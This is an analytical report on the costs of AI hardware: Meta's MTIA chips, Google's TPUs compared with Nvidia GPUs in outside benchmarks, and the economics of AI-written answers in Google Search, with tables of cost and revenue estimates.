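Language models fit the chip worst, because it has to read nearly all of a model's weights to write each token. The weights of the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 take up 14 GB in 16-bit numbers, and reading them from LPDDR memory takes about 68 milliseconds, so the chip missed the limit of 60 milliseconds per token in Meta's tests. It read the prompt fast enough, because it can process many prompt tokens in each pass through the weights.

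### The next four chips

Meta's newer chips all use HBM. In March 2026 the company announced four of them and said it could release a new one about every six months because it builds them from separate pieces of silicon that it can upgrade one at a time. The last three share the same racks and network, so Meta can install each one without redesigning the rest of the system.

| Chip | Main purpose | Plan in March 2026 | Later news |
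|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training ranking models | In production | Results published in August |
| MTIA 400 ("Iris") | Generative AI, also ranking | Lab tests finished | Manufacturing due to start in September 2026 |
| MTIA 450 ("Arke") | Running generative AI models | Mass deployment in early 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 ("Astrid") | Running generative AI models | Mass deployment in 2027 | End of 2027 |

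The Spokesman-Review (2026) gives the code names. The Standard's *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* attributes the September date for Iris to an internal memo that Reuters saw. Testing took six weeks and found no major problems.

The later dates come from an interview with Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice president of engineering, which 杨 reported in Chinese in *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*. Meta received its first 12 samples of the MTIA 450 on 1 September, and their measured performance was within 2% to 3% of the simulations. Song still expected months of debugging. The schedule has slipped by a few months at most, far less than the first MTIA's did.

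None of the four directly replaces MTIA 2i as a cheap chip for serving ranking models. Meta says the last three can run every kind of work, but it plans to use them mainly for generative AI inference into 2027. The MTIA 500 has 4.5 times the memory bandwidth of the MTIA 300 and 25 times the peak arithmetic speed. The arithmetic figure compares an 8-bit format on the MTIA 300 with a 4-bit format on the MTIA 500, so it is a poor guide to speed on ranking models that run at 16 bits. The extra bandwidth could help with embedding tables, but Meta would have to pay for the HBM it avoided in MTIA 2i. It has published no cost comparison for any of the four.

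Meta has published a ranking result for the MTIA 300, but it covers training. In August 2026 the company reported that a production recommendation model with 150 billion parameters spent 3.9 times less time on communication when it ran on 40 of the chips than on an equivalent GPU cluster. Separate circuits handle the communication, so it slows the arithmetic by less than 0.5%. The overall speedup depends on how much of the training time on GPUs went to communication. If it was 30%, training would be about 1.3 times as fast.

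Meta dropped a fifth chip, Olympus, which it had planned for 2028 or 2029 to both train and run models. Tech Brew (2026) cited a report that the chip had run into development problems. Song said cost was a main reason, and that a chip for both jobs would be unacceptable at the scale of several gigawatts if it cost about 30% more. Both explanations could be true, since fixing a troubled design also costs money.

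### Why Meta still buys GPUs and rents TPUs

Meta has committed to more than one gigawatt of its own chips over the 12 months from September 2026. The memo set a target of 14 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, up from the 7 gigawatts planned for 2026, according to Profit's *Meta to begin production of in house AI chip in September* (2026). Meta's own chips would make up about a seventh of that increase if the two periods matched. The memo also described installing the latest GPUs as costly and slow.

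GPUs will therefore provide much of the rest. Dataconomy reported that in February 2026 Meta agreed to buy up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs from AMD over several years. Meta has also signed a large deal with Nvidia. Some of this capacity will run ranking models that are too complex for MTIA 2i, though Meta does not publish how much.

Meta is also becoming a large customer for Google's TPUs. Some already run in its own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* that in December 2026 Meta was close to leasing about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, a venture backed by the investment firm Blackstone and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta was also close to a separate deal with Google Cloud. Each deal could be worth tens of billions of dollars,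 and the terms of both could still change.

The Crux lease alone would involve over a third as much power as Meta has committed to its own new chips. The lease is weak evidence about which chip is cheapest, because Meta needs more computing than any one supplier can deliver quickly, and the rent would include other companies' profits. The reports also do not specify whether the TPUs would run ranking models or generative AI.

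## Outside benchmarks and estimates of TPU cost

Google and Meta measured their own chips, but neither has published a chip's cost in dollars. To calculate the cost per query, an outsider needs to know how fast the chip runs a given model and what it costs per hour. Anyone who can rent a chip can measure its speed. The hourly cost is usually an estimate because large buyers negotiate prices privately, and any error in it changes the cost per query by the same percentage.

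### Speed ratios and price ratios

The server comparison that Kim and colleagues use gets around the secrecy because it needs only ratios. If the infrastructure for each server costs as much as the more expensive server, it comes down to one formula:

cost of A relative to B = (price ratio + 1) ÷ (2 × throughput ratio)

The throughput ratio depends on the job. Kim and colleagues compared Intel's Gaudi 2 with Nvidia's H100 on language models, which read the whole prompt at once and then write the answer one token at a time. The H100 read prompts up to twice as fast. With 8-bit numbers, the two chips wrote answers at about the same speed, because writing depends mostly on memory and leaves much of the H100's arithmetic capacity idle. If a Gaudi 2 server cost half as much as an H100 server, reading prompts would cost 50% more on the Gaudi 2 and writing answers would cost 25% less.

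### Ironwood against Nvidia's B200 and B300

The best outside test of a recent TPU is InferenceX, a benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In September 2026, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan published the first third-party inference results for Google's Ironwood chip in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They ran Qwen3.5, an open language model with 397 billion parameters, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, and all three chips used 8-bit floating-point numbers.

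| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens a second per chip at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token with 256 requests at once | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

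At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood costs about 19% less than the B200 and 34% less than the B300. These prices include both the prompt and the answer, so they are not comparable with prices that include only the answer. A whole request costs about 0.16 cents on Ironwood, 0.20 cents on the B200 and 0.25 cents on the B300.

The same chips cost much less per token when users accept slower answers, because each chip can then serve more people at once. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. SemiAnalysis's headline figure of "up to 50%" comes from this setting. But the average user waited more than five seconds for the answer to begin, which is longer than on either GPU and would be far too slow for a search page or a feed.

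GPUs did better in some of the other comparisons. The B200 was cheaper than Ironwood at a median response time of around 30 seconds. GPUs also did better when they used 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood cannot process natively, although using 4-bit numbers lowered the quality of the answers.

In the main test, the same chips read the prompts and wrote the answers. Many large services use separate groups of chips for these two jobs, and Nvidia's software for this was further along than what Google offers to outsiders. With the jobs split, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, did about 30% more work per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times. In that comparison, Ironwood ran without the split, but SemiAnalysis used its lower estimate of what the chip costs Google itself. Ibarra and colleagues expected the gap to close within months.

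The test was not fully independent of Google. Google chose Qwen3.5 as the first model to tune, its engineers did much of the work, and some of the changes were specifically for InferenceX. One set of changes raised throughput by 13% when four requests were running at once. The software was still in private testing, so other companies could not yet repeat the result.

The choice of model matters because Ironwood's matrix grid, like the first TPU's, is 256 units wide and suits some models better than others. One part of Meta's Llama 3 8B model can use at most half of the grid, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss the limit is a quarter. Ibarra and colleagues say it makes sense for Google to start with models that fit the hardware well, so the Qwen3.5 result is probably better than a typical model would achieve without similar tuning.

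The GPU results may also have improved since. In November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) turned to long, multi-step tasks for AI agents and described a counter-submission from Nvidia.

### Internal and external cost of ownership

The cost per token also depends on who owns the chip. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* defines internal total cost of ownership (TCO) as the hourly cost to the company that designs and runs the chip, and external TCO as the cost to a customer who buys or rents it, including the seller's profit. SemiAnalysis estimates Ironwood's internal TCO at about $1.03 per chip-hour.

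The published ratios imply the other hourly costs. At $1.03 an hour, Ironwood produced 76.7% more tokens per dollar than the B200 but only 5% more per hour, so the B200 must cost about 1.68 times as much per hour, or $1.73. The same method gives about $2.26 for the B300 and $1.21 for a customer's Ironwood, roughly 17% more than Google pays.

At 100 tokens a second per user, the TPU's cost falls from 18.1 to about 15.4 cents per million tokens if Google owns the chips. That is 31% less than on the B200 and 44% less than on the B300. The lower figure applies to Google's own search and ads, while a company like Meta, which is deciding whether to buy TPUs or GPUs, needs the higher one.

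All these costs come from a model that SemiAnalysis built and sells to clients, and outsiders cannot check them against Google's accounts. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI* reports that an earlier version of the model put Google's cost per Ironwood chip about 44% below that of a comparable Nvidia GB200 system. The 2026 figures imply a 40% gap with the B200. The two estimates are close, but that adds little confidence because both come from the same firm.

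In a separate estimate, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak assumed that Google sells TPUs at a 30% gross margin, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. A buyer would then pay about 43% more than the hardware costs Google. That markup would raise the total hourly cost by only 17% if hardware made up about 41% of Google's internal TCO, with power, buildings and other costs making up the rest. This is possible, since Google has said that the accelerator itself can be under 25% of an inference system's TCO.

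Google rents TPUs to outside customers through its cloud service, sells systems for customers' own data centres, and supplies a cloud venture with the investment firm Blackstone. In November 2026 Google said the business had nearly 100 customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers*. Ibarra and colleagues report that Anthropic, the largest outside user, has committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting about 600,000.

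### Margin, design and utilisation

A custom chip can save money because its owner avoids a chip vendor's profit margin, because the design suits the work, or because the owner keeps the chips busier. The InferenceX results give some idea of how much each matters but cannot fully separate them.

Part of the benefit of a better design should be speed. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood did 5% more work per chip than the B200. At 100 tokens a second, it did about 14% less, judging by the costs in the table. Google's design therefore had no consistent lead in speed on this model. The design may still make the chip cheaper to manufacture or power, but that would appear only in the hourly cost.

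Ironwood's advantage is its lower hourly cost, and Nvidia's margin could account for nearly all of the difference. If 60% of the B200's $1.73 an hour pays for hardware from Nvidia, and Nvidia keeps 70% of that as gross margin, the B200 would cost about $1.00 an hour without the margin, almost the same as Ironwood costs Google. Both percentages are assumptions, and SemiAnalysis reserves its itemised costs for paying subscribers, so the example shows only that the margin could be large enough to explain the gap.

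Margin and design also affect each other. Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *TPUv5e*, argue that a company paying Nvidia's prices should get as much work as possible out of each expensive chip, even if that takes a lot of power. Google pays a lower margin, so it can choose smaller chips that run cooler. Nvidia's H100 used about twice the power of the TPU v5 and about five times that of the smaller TPU v5e.

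Benchmarks give every chip a steady supply of requests, so they provide almost no information about utilisation. If Google kept its chips 60% busy and a smaller company managed 40%, Google's cost per query would be a third lower on identical hardware. That saving would come from Google's scale and mix of services, and Google could get most of it with GPUs too. The closest evidence that a chip's design can improve utilisation is the extra gain from Meta's small MTIA chips in live service, though changes in load explain only part of it.

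### The Gemma 4 comparison

Most companies cannot buy TPUs at a negotiated price, so they rent them. Kishnani, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU*, tested rented chips on an open Google language model with 31 billion parameters. They trained it further on circuit-design code, then served it to simulated users. For serving, they compared eight Trillium TPUs at $21.52 an hour with two H100 GPUs at $22.12 an hour, a setup chosen to cost about the same.

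The paper claims that the TPU is 1.82 times cheaper for one training run plus a day of serving, but its table gives that ratio for training plus one hour of serving. With a full day of serving, the ratio is about 1.14.

| Work included | TPU | GPU | GPU cost ÷ TPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | $56.11 | $119.23 | 2.12 |
| Training and 1 hour of serving | $77.63 | $141.35 | 1.82 |
| Training and 8 hours of serving | $228.27 | $296.19 | 1.30 |
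| Training and 24 hours of serving | $572.59 | $650.11 | 1.14 |
| Training and 30 days of serving (calculated) | $15,551 | $16,046 | 1.03 |

Training on the TPU saved a one-time $63, while serving on it saved only 60 cents an hour. Search and ad services run their models around the clock, so the 30-day ratio, which is close to 1, is the most relevant to them.

Even at equal hourly prices, cost per query could differ if one system did more work per hour. With prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the GPUs were 3% cheaper per token. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, the TPUs were 41% cheaper. Kishnani and colleagues extend that finding to all longer prompts, but their throughput figures give a saving of only about 9% at 8,192 tokens and 33% at around 16,000.

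These results look unreliable. On the TPUs, the median wait for the first token was 1,013 milliseconds with prompts of 8,192 tokens but 62 milliseconds with prompts twice as long, and each run used just 30 prompts. The two systems also seem to have stored their working notes on each prompt differently. The paper's results table lists 8-bit numbers for the TPUs and 16-bit numbers for the GPUs, which would let the TPUs hold notes for twice as many requests in the same space, though another passage gives 16 bits for both. Testing the GPUs with 8-bit notes might have reduced the gap.

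Rental prices are also a poor guide to what the chips cost. The TPUs in the test rented for $2.69 per chip-hour, more than twice the $1.21 that SemiAnalysis's model implies for a customer who buys the newer Ironwood. Each H100 rented for $11.06 an hour, over six times the implied cost of owning a B200. Google sets the rent for both systems, so the test's cost comparison reflects Google's cloud prices more than the chips themselves.

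### MLPerf's recommendation test

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, a set of standard tests in which companies submit results for their own systems under common rules. Unlike InferenceX, MLPerf includes a recommendation model. MLCommons introduced a new version of it, DLRMv3, for the round of inference results published in April 2026. DLRMv3 follows Meta's sequence model HSTU. It reads about 7,000 of a person's past events and scores 2,000 candidates, and its embedding table takes up 1 TB. In the live-serving test, 99% of requests must finish within 80 milliseconds.

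The model needs 260 billion operations for one pass over a person's history, which the system can reuse for every candidate. Spread over 2,000 candidates, that is about 0.13 billion each, slightly below the range for Meta's late-stage ranking models. MLCommons counts all 260 billion for each candidate, so its claim that the model needs 6,500 times as many operations per candidate as the previous version exaggerates the change. The total per request is still more than three times the 80 billion that Meta gave for its HSTU ranking model.

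Nvidia reported 99,997 queries a second on the serving test but did not say in its announcement how many GPUs this took, so the cost per query can't be calculated from that figure. MLCommons' example code handled 1,000 queries a second on eight H100s and narrowly missed the deadline, with a 99th-percentile latency of 82 milliseconds. The average query took 60 milliseconds, including 26 for GPU computation and 15 for copying data to the GPUs. MLCommons wrote the code as a simple starting point, so a well-tuned system should do much better.

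No TPU result was available for comparison. According to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, Google submitted Trillium to the April 2025 inference round but no TPU to the next one, in September. It did not submit Ironwood in April 2026 either. MLPerf measures speed, so even with a TPU result, a buyer would need an estimate of each chip's hourly cost.

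Google has continued to take part in other MLPerf tests. Google (2026) announced ten results in the November 2026 training round, using both Ironwood and Nvidia GPUs. Google also joined the March 2026 demonstration of MLPerf Endpoints, a newer test for generative AI services. Training results are weak evidence about serving ads. That includes a GPU result in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), where the computer maker ASUS trained an older recommendation model in about 2.3 minutes on eight GPUs.

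DLRMv3 is also limited as a guide to real ranking because its data is simulated. MLCommons found no public dataset with long enough histories and enough items, so it simulated five million users and a billion items. A chip can serve more lookups from fast on-chip memory when people often return to the same popular items. If the simulated users behave differently from real ones, a chip with a lot of this memory could perform better or worse on the benchmark than in production.

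### Why language-model results may not apply to ads

The most detailed outside tests run language models, which use a chip differently from most ad rankers, and this can change which chip comes out ahead. A buyer who tested Meta's MTIA 2i only on language models would have rejected it, even though it was cheaper than the GPU for ranking. Ironwood could look better on language models than it would on ranking, because its memory speed and lookup cores have grown more slowly than its arithmetic.

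Some of the InferenceX work is relevant to newer recommendation models, though. Processing a long prompt is similar to processing a person's long history, and Kuaishou's ad system already generates its choices much as a language model does. In the language-model tests, Google's engineers also used Ironwood's lookup cores to gather and combine data for Qwen3.5, and one such change raised throughput by 4% to 14%. A platform that moves its ranking to these newer models can learn more from InferenceX than one that mostly runs table lookups.

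An ad ranker has to answer in about 100 milliseconds, while the requests in InferenceX took seconds. The TPU's cost advantage could be larger or smaller under a 100-millisecond limit, and none of these outside tests measures it.

### The case for GPUs

Nvidia mainly argues that software updates keep speeding up GPUs that buyers already own, and says this keeps older GPUs productive for years. Its GB300 NVL72 racks served the language model DeepSeek-R1 2.7 times as fast in April 2026 as they had six months earlier, which cut the cost per token by more than 60%. Dave Salvator, an Nvidia director, told Key Context that such gains affect the economics of companies running AI fairly immediately.

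The 2.7-fold gain is larger than Ironwood's lead over the B200 in any of the InferenceX results. But it came in the first months after a new system's debut, when engineers often find the easiest improvements. On an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, the gain on the same racks was 1.5-fold. TPU software is improving too, so the GPU may not be the only chip to get faster.

Supporters of GPUs also value their flexibility. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes GPUs as the default choice because they run almost any model and have the most mature software. Engineers have written years of code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving that code to another chip is expensive. Kishnani and colleagues needed about a week to move one training job to TPUs, and Google's engineers spent hundreds of hours tuning Qwen3.5. A small platform may never recover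 that cost, while a large one can spread it over billions of requests.

A higher advertised speed does not remove this problem. Patel and Singh cite a test in which AMD's MI300X reached only 620 trillion operations a second out of an advertised 1,307 trillion. It was slower than Nvidia's H100, which has a lower peak speed, because AMD's software was less mature.

Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips are the better choice for stable work at high volume. Ad ranking has the volume, but Meta's ad models are growing so quickly that the work may not be stable enough. If a platform's plans change, it can switch a GPU to another model or to training much more easily than a custom chip.

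A company can also sell its used GPUs, or rent them out, because many others know how to use them. Meta has no obvious buyer for a used MTIA chip. In the earlier break-even example, a custom chip saved $17,600 for each GPU with a total cost of $40,000. Resale would cancel that saving only if the used GPU sold for at least $17,600 after four years, about 60% to 70% of the $25,000 to $30,000 that Patel and Singh give as the price of a new H100. That seems unlikely, but a sale at $5,000 would still reduce the saving from 44% to 36% of the GPU's net cost.

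## The cost of AI-written answers in search

Google now writes answers to many searches as well as listing links. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary results, and AI Mode lets people search by holding a conversation. Both use Gemini, Google's family of language models. In the earlier example, scoring 30 pages with a BERT-style model cost about 0.0003 cents. Using a language model to read several pages and write an answer can cost hundreds of times as much, partly because the model has to run again for every token it writes.

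### The 2023 forecast

In February 2023, days after Microsoft announced that it had put an OpenAI model into Bing, Patel and Ahmad estimated in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (2023) how Google's profit would change if a model like ChatGPT answered every search. Their sources said Google handled about 320,000 searches a second, or 10.1 trillion a year. Google's 2022 search revenue of $162.45 billion therefore came to 1.61 cents per search. They applied the 34.15% operating margin of the business segment that includes search, which gave a cost of 1.06 cents per search and a profit of 0.55 cents.

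One estimate of ChatGPT's cost is based on 13 million daily users who each received 15 answers of about 2,000 tokens. The assumed model had 175 billion parameters and ran on Nvidia A100 GPUs that cost $1 an hour each and sat idle half the time. On those assumptions, 195 million answers a day cost $694,444, or 0.36 cents each.

At that price, answering every Google search would have cost $36 billion a year. It would also have taken 4.1 million GPUs, in servers and networks costing over $100 billion. Patel and Ahmad called this a thought experiment and said it would never happen, since it assumed no improvement in software or hardware. But they expected written answers to hurt Google's margins, and quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that the gross margin of search would "drop forever".

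### Revenue per search depends on the count

In 2016 Google said it handled at least 2 trillion searches a year, and it did not update that public count until 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*. In March 2025 it raised the figure to more than 5 trillion, citing internal data from that January, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025). The table applies each count to the 2022 revenue and to the forecast's 0.36 cents per answer.

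| Count used | Searches a year | Revenue per search | Yearly cost of answering every search | Operating margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | 2 trillion | 8.1 cents | $7 billion | 30% |
| Google, 2025 | 5 trillion | 3.2 cents | $18 billion | 23% |
| Patel and Ahmad, 2023 | 10.1 trillion | 1.6 cents | $36 billion | 12% |

Google's two search counts are minimums, so the revenue per search in those rows is a maximum. Using the 2025 count doubles the revenue per search and halves the forecast damage. Google probably handled fewer searches in 2022 than in 2025, which would reduce the damage further. Patel and Ahmad did not explain what the 320,000 searches a second covered, but the figure may have included automated traffic that Google leaves out of its own count.

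Revenue has grown since then. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives $63.35 billion for "Google Search and other" in the third quarter of 2026, or $253 billion a year at that rate. That is 5.1 cents per search if Google still handles 5 trillion searches a year, and 4.2 cents if the number has grown to 6 trillion. Both figures are somewhat too high for search alone, because the revenue line also covers ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play store.

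### What happened to Google's revenue and profit

By autumn 2025, Google's AI Overviews had 2 billion users and its AI Mode had 75 million a day, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of Alphabet's earnings call. Ads shown with AI Overviews earned at about the same rate as ads in traditional search, according to the same summary.

The operating margin of Google Services, the segment that includes search, rose from 34.15% in 2022 to 41.9% in the last quarter of 2025, despite predictions that margins would collapse. It was about 41% in the third quarter of 2026. Search revenue was running 56% above its 2022 level.

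This is limited evidence about the cost of answers, because Google Services also includes YouTube, subscriptions and devices, and a gain in one business can offset a loss in another. In 2023 Alphabet also started spreading the cost of its servers over six years instead of four, which raised reported profit without reducing the cost of producing answers.

The next table shows search revenue growth alongside Alphabet's capital spending, which is mostly on servers, data centres and networks. The growth rates come from Alphabet's earnings calls, including *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (Alphabet, 2026) and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). The spending figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

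| Quarter | Search revenue, change on a year earlier | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | +15% | $24.0 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +17% | $27.9 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | +19% | $35.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +17% | $44.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +12% | $51.4 billion |

Google gave low earnings from AI Mode as one reason for the slowdown in search growth (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*). Investors reacted badly, and Rijo (2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*) put the fall in Alphabet's market value at $482 billion. Google has since begun taking AI Mode ads outside the United States for the first time (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*).

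Ad clicks on Google's own sites rose 8% in that quarter and the average price per click rose 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, but he gave no figure. If searches grew by more than 12%, revenue per search fell. At 15%, it would have fallen by almost 3%. Patel and Ahmad warned in 2023 that putting ads into a language model's answer would be difficult, and that warning has proved more accurate than their figure for computing costs.

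Capital spending reduces reported profit gradually, through depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation rose from $15.3 billion in 2024 to $21.1 billion in 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was $8.4 billion, up 49% from a year earlier. If 60% of that quarter's $51.4 billion in capital spending went on servers that last six years and the rest on buildings and networks that last 20, it will add about $1.5 billion to each quarter's depreciation once all of it is in use. Current margins therefore leave out much of the cost of the hardware Alphabet is buying now.

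Alphabet's depreciation also gives a rough ceiling on what written answers cost. Its third-quarter depreciation, divided by 1.5 trillion searches, comes to about 0.6 cents per search. That figure leaves out electricity, staff and rented data centres, but it includes every machine and building Alphabet owns, and most of the equipment does other work, such as serving cloud customers and training new models.

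### The 78% cut in Gemini's serving cost

Pichai said in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that Google had lowered "Gemini serving unit costs" by 78% over 2025. A cut of that size lets Google serve about 4.5 times as much per dollar. He credited "model optimizations, efficiency and utilization improvements" but did not say how much each contributed.

He did not mention new chips in that sentence, though "efficiency" may include them. Many combinations of improvements could produce a 78% fall in cost. If Google raised utilisation from 40% to 60%, a 1.5-fold gain, and moved the work to chips that cost 44% less, a 1.8-fold gain, better models and software would have had to supply only another 1.7-fold gain. With the same rise in utilisation but no change of chips, they would have had to supply a 3-fold gain. The 78% figure is good evidence that serving Gemini became much cheaper, but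 it is almost no evidence of how much TPUs contributed.

The unit is also unclear. It could be a token, a prompt or an average over several models, and an average can fall because people use a cheaper model more. Suppose a large model costs $1 per million tokens, a small one costs 10 cents, and each handles half the tokens. The average is 55 cents. If the small model's share rises to 90%, the average falls 65% to 19 cents, even though neither model has become cheaper to run.

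Total spending on inference probably still rose. Google was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in autumn 2025, 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Alphabet Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. If the cost per token fell by 78% while the number of tokens grew 20-fold, total spending would have more than quadrupled.

### Energy per prompt

In August 2025 Google reported how much energy its Gemini app uses, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours: 0.14 for the accelerators, 0.06 for the servers' ordinary processors and memory, 0.02 for idle machines held in reserve, and 0.02 for cooling and other building overheads. Counting only the busy accelerators, as many earlier estimates had done, would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

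The figure leaves out training, the network between the data centre and the user, and the user's device. Shaolei Ren, who studies data-centre water use at the University of California, Riverside, objected that the paper's separate water figure omitted the water that power stations use.

The bigger problem for estimating cost is that the paper reports a median. If nine people ask short questions that take 0.24 watt-hours each and a tenth asks for a long report that takes 10, the median is still 0.24 watt-hours, but the average is about 1.2, and Google's energy bill depends on the average. The paper also covered only text prompts in the Gemini app, so AI Overviews and AI Mode may use more or less energy per answer.

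The measurement still allows a rough check on cost. The GPU in *Beyond Benchmarks* drew 0.6 kilowatts including building losses, so 0.24 watt-hours would run it for 1.4 seconds. At $0.78 to $1.40 an hour, depending on whether the price includes the surrounding equipment, each prompt would cost 0.03 to 0.06 cents. This is about a tenth of the 2023 estimate for ChatGPT. The electricity alone would cost 0.0024 cents at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

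Google reported that the energy used for a median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and credited its software. That is a 97% cut, compared with the 78% cut reported in the earnings call. The two figures cover different periods and may count different things, but both suggest that cost estimates for AI-written answers go out of date within months.

### Ways to make written answers cheaper

The simplest way to save money is to write answers for only some searches. Someone who types the name of their bank wants a link, so a summary would waste money. Writing answers for only a quarter of searches cuts the average cost of answers per search by three-quarters. But questions that suit a written answer often earn nothing. AdExchanger's *Google shakes off its troubles and outperforms on revenue yet again* notes that many Google searches return no ads because advertisers see no commercial value in them.

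A search engine could also favour the people who are worth most to advertisers. In 2023, Patel described this as a dystopia in which rich people get the best search engine and everyone else gets a cheaper one. Meta follows the same economic logic when it runs its largest ad model only for selected requests.

Caching works better for AI Overviews than for AI Mode. Many people type the same short question, but queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, so fewer match exactly. Many are also follow-up questions that depend on the previous answer. In January 2026 Google added a feature to AI Mode that draws on a person's own data, and answers based on that data can't be reused for other people.

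Shorter answers also cost less. The 2023 forecast assumed answers of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. On the same model and chips, a 300-token summary would have cost about 0.05 cents to write instead of 0.36, plus something for reading the source pages. Answer length may therefore account for much of the gap between the forecast and what happened.

Smaller models cost less per token. Google released its first chatbot, Bard, in 2023 with a lightweight model that it said needed much less computing power. Patel and Ahmad thought Google had no choice, because its largest models would reduce its profit margins too much. In January 2026 Google moved AI Overviews to Gemini 3, then its newest generation of models. Alphabet did not say which size of model they use, and a small Gemini 3 model could well be cheaper to run than a large older one.

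Longer queries could also earn more. Someone who searches for a waterproof two-person tent under $200 tells advertisers far more than someone who types "tent". If the extra detail raises the chance of a click from 2% to 3% at $1.50 a click, expected revenue rises from 3 cents to 4.5 cents. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said in February 2026 that Gemini had made it easier to place ads on long, complex searches that had been hard to earn money from. Google was then testing ads below AI Mode's answers and special offers for shoppers who were ready to buy. Third-quarter results suggest that these ads and offers have not yet closed the gap with ordinary search.

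### Cost and revenue per answer

The next table shows the estimated cost of three kinds of answer. The estimates use a cost of 15.4 cents per million tokens, which SemiAnalysis's figures imply for an Ironwood chip owned by Google, and assume 40% utilisation. Each example has eight tokens read for every one written, as in SemiAnalysis's test. The short answer uses a smaller model that costs a fifth as much per token. Revenue is 4.2 cents per search, and the yearly totals assume 6 trillion searches.

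| Answer | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per answer | Share of revenue per search | Yearly cost on a quarter of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary, small model | 2,400 | 300 | 0.02 cents | 0.5% | $0.3 billion |
| Full answer, large model | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.35 cents | 8% | $5 billion |
| Long research answer, large model | 32,000 | 4,000 | 1.4 cents | 33% | $21 billion |

The cost of a median Gemini prompt, judged by its energy use, falls between those in the first two rows. The full answer costs almost the same as the ChatGPT answer in the 2023 forecast, even though its model is more than twice as large and first reads 8,000 tokens of source material.

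Google could easily afford the short summary on every search. Putting the full answer on every search would cost $21 billion a year, about a fifth of search's operating profit if search earns the same margin as the whole segment. The long answer would take about four-fifths of that profit, so it makes sense only for a minority of searches or for subscribers.

A drop in ad revenue can easily outweigh the computing cost. If people who get a full answer click fewer ads and ad revenue falls by 8%, Google loses as much as it spent on writing the answer. A chip that halved the computing cost would save 0.17 cents per answer, which a 4% drop in ad revenue would cancel. AI Mode's low ad revenue may therefore be a bigger problem for Google than its computing bill.

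Revenue also varies widely between searches. Suppose, as a simplification, that it all comes from the fifth of searches that have ads at the top of the page. Each of those earns 21 cents, and a full answer costs less than 2% of that. The other four-fifths earn nothing, so the 0.35 cents spent on an answer is a loss unless it leads the person to search again. Google would need about one extra average search for every 12 such answers to cover their cost with the added revenue, or one for every five to cover it with the added profit at the current margin.

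These cost estimates are probably too low while Google is short of chips, because a chip that writes search answers cannot serve a cloud customer at the same time. Pichai said in February 2026 that he expected the shortage to last through the year. Google rents out the older Trillium chip for $2.69 an hour, and Ironwood costs Google an estimated $1.03 an hour. If Google could rent out Ironwood at Trillium's price, the full answer would cost it about 0.9 cents in lost rent.

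### What Alphabet's accounts leave out

Alphabet does not report how much money it saves by using TPUs instead of GPUs. Its accounts record only what it spent, so they don't show what GPUs would have cost. They do include the cloud business's revenue from selling complete TPU systems. Alphabet's inventory also rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet did not explain the increase, but it may partly be TPU systems awaiting sale.

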